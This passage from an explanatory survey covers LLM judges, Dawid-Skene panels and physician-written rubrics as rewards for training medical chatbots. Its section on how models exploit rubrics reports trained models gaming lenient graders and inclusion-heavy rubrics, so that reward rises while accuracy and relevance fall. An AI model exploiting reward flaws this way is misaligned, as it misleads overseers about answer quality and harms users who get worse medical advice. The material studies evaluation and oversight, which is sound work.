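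Model judges now beat generalists on at least some tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models labeling text agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the coders less, though that test used only 20 texts. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team's experience with math and code, described earlier, also suggests that models can beat generalists. But *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of how linguists label evaluative language, recommends checking for every new task whether a model outperforms trained non-experts.

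### Panels of judges

Several judges can vote on the same comparison, and the Dawid-Skene model can estimate how reliable each one is. *AGORA* (2026) includes it among methods for combining judges on small evaluation sets. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses it to rank verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong. As with human raters, Dawid-Skene can't tell whether a unanimous panel is right.

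Kohli tested the Dawid-Skene model on three datasets about reasoning from short texts and on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The last column gives the estimated accuracy of a majority vote of the nine judges if their errors were independent.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single judge | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
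| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat the panel no matter how Kohli combined the votes. Finding the best judge requires questions with known answers. A developer who has a few of these in a subject may do better to use them to pick one judge for that subject than to pay for a panel of nine.

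Judges make the same mistakes partly because developers train them on overlapping web text, tune them toward similar preferences, and sometimes train them on other models' answers. Choosing judges from different companies helped little in Kohli's tests. On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39 when they came from different companies and about 0.44 when they came from the same one. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. When all nine judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

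Human annotators seem to be more independent than model judges. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth four to six independent votes on the text-reasoning datasets, while the nine model judges are worth little more than two. But the "correct" label in those datasets was the one most of 100 people chose, so a misconception shared by most people would count as correct. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about subjects like heart drugs, where generalists may share a mistake.

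Kohli cites CARE, a method that models the correlations between judges and reduces errors in the combined verdict by up to 25%. However, it can't correct an error that every judge shares.

### From criteria to reward

A rubric changes what the judge has to know. Suppose a cardiologist writes "tells the user not to stop metoprolol suddenly" as a criterion. The judge, usually called a grader in this role, no longer needs to know whether stopping is dangerous. It only has to find the warning in the answer. Training then works as follows:

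1. An expert writes criteria for a prompt and gives each a weight, which is negative for faults.
2. The model being trained writes several answers.
3. The grader decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. A program adds up the weights of those criteria and divides by the sum of the positive weights. The result is the reward.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

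*ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of one rubric, for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for advice on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not recommending professional help if symptoms such as numbness or worsening headaches appear.

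On these three criteria alone, an answer with the posture advice and the warning scores 9/15, or 0.60. An answer that replaces the warning with the suggestion to make more calls scores (9 + 6 − 5)/15, or 0.67. Training on this fragment would therefore favor the answer without the warning. Other physicians might well have chosen different weights, and a rubric makes that choice visible, unlike a click on the better answer.

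Rubrics also save experts' time. If a model writes 16 answers to a prompt, there are 120 pairs to compare. If a physician instead writes 11 criteria for that prompt, the grader can use them to score all 16 answers and any later ones. But a mistake in the criteria affects all of those scores, whereas mistakes by different raters on separate pairs may partly cancel out.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 such judgments and found a split in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two who marked that share at random would disagree about 35% of the time. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, so clearer test cases might help more than adding physicians.

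Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Their reliability could still vary by subject, since a cardiologist who judges heart questions well and skin questions badly could be of average strictness. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of judging within one's own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had graded, and they warn that the test could easily have missed a real effect.

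The automatic grader does about as well as this standard allows. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against physicians on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that weights "met" and "not met" equally. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether rubrics improve training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and evaluated it on 1,000 others using the physicians' criteria. In the rubric versions below, the grader read the criteria and gave one overall score instead of adding up weights, which had worked slightly better in their main tests.

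| What the grader saw besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer, even though physicians also wrote the test criteria. An expert may therefore contribute as much by supplying or approving a good answer as by listing everything it should contain. *Rubricon* (2026) trains on automatically written rubrics and reserves expert-written ones for testing.

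Experts can also edit rubrics that models draft. For *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, people revised model-written rubrics, mostly by tightening criteria that were too lenient or vague. *Thomson* (2026) describes using experts' annotations both to derive a judge's criteria and to test the judge. In each case, a few experts set a standard that software applies many times, so each expert's knowledge of the subject matters more.

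### How models exploit rubrics

When a rubric is used as a reward, the model being trained learns to target the rubric's defects, according to *RubricCraft* (2026). Mahmoud and colleagues measured two kinds of defect by training a small model on medical and scientific rubrics. One kind is in the grader. With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the reward kept rising, but much of the increase was false. Of the criteria that the grader had newly credited, three frontier judges unanimously rejected 39% at the start of medical training and 65% by the end. The model's HealthBench score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain.

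The grader made three kinds of mistakes about equally often: it gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, counted something as stated when the answer only implied it, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. On a metoprolol rubric, it might give full credit for "talk to your doctor about your medication" when the criterion requires a warning against stopping the drug suddenly.

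A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, kept the rejected share at 15% to 21% in medicine, with no upward trend. But it could not fix the other kind of defect, in the rubric itself. The frontier judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they had the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78% without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

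Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something and only 9% penalized errors or other faults. An expert can list the facts an answer needs, but can't foresee every false statement a model might add. A criterion such as "contains no false claims about heart drugs" would cover them all, but the grader would again need to know the subject.

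Models had generated most of these rubrics, so better experts might have avoided some of the gaps. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less one-sided, with 76% of the weight on inclusion, yet the trained models showed the same pattern there. No physicians compared the answers in this experiment, so the frontier judges may have undervalued completeness, but their separate scores for factual correctness make it unlikely that this explains the whole result.

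*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic, and its subtitle describes training as "robust to erroneous rewards". The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of error. Random grading errors mostly weaken the reward, as random labeling errors do, while a model can learn to exploit errors that always favor the same kind of answer.

Developers can reduce the errors that come from the grader by giving it less to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides criteria into two kinds. For the first, the grader extracts a value from the answer and a program checks it. The second kind needs judgment. The paper trains the grader on the median verdict of several frontier models, which removes mistakes made by only one model but keeps those that most of the models share.

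### Helping generalists judge

A developer can keep generalist raters and give them an assistant that searches for information or criticizes the answers. In the earlier study, 46 physicians followed a model's advice more often when it cited a source, whether or not the advice was right, which suggests that an assistant would help when its own advice is right.

Suppose a generalist working alone picks the better of two answers 56% of the time. The table shows how often the generalist would be right with the assistant's advice, assuming they accept and resist advice at the same rates as those physicians and never abandon a correct choice that the assistant supports.

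| How often the assistant is right | No advice | Advice without a citation | Advice with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 69% | 83% |
| 20% | 56% | 55% | 34% |

A good assistant helps the generalist a great deal, but the developer would get more accurate labels from the assistant alone, which is right 90% of the time. On questions the assistant usually gets wrong, its cited advice makes the generalist much less accurate.

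Real generalists may react differently from physicians. In Hwang and colleagues' study, near-experts deferred to the model judge more often than deep experts did. The study didn't establish who was right, so some of that deference may have reflected learning rather than misplaced trust.

Expert-written criteria may be a safer aid than a verdict, because the rater learns what to look for without being told which answer is better. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped model judges of every size distinguish a good medical answer from a deliberately damaged version, and helped the smallest judges most. They tested only models, but if the result holds for people, a generalist with a cardiologist's checklist could judge the metoprolol answers well without learning any pharmacology.

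### When few experts can check the answer

As models improve, specialists may also become unable to tell which of two answers is right. Agreement with experts then stops being a good measure of a judge. If physicians mark 85% of criteria correctly, a perfect judge will agree with them 85% of the time, while a judge that copies their mistakes will agree more often. Rubrics have a similar limit, because an answer gets no extra credit for including a better treatment that the physician who wrote the rubric hadn't thought of.

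Evaluations that use stronger models as judges still need independently established answers. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's bias can at most halve the number of true labels the evaluation needs.

Those labels can come from checking specific results or claims instead of from an expert's impression of the whole answer. Tests can show whether a program works, and an experiment can show whether a predicted reaction takes place. Experts can also check parts of an answer they couldn't have written. A cardiologist who can't find fault with a complicated treatment plan can still look up whether the trial it cites exists, and whether the trial's patients resembled the one being treated. These checks take much longer than choosing between two answers, so they suit a small random sample and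 the cases where good judges disagree.

Other judgments don't depend on knowing more than the model. Someone has to decide how much risk a medical chatbot should accept before sending a user to a doctor, and psychiatrists A, B and C would not all choose the same policy. The man taking metoprolol can report whether he understood the warning and what he did next, which neither a cardiologist nor a model can learn from the answer alone.
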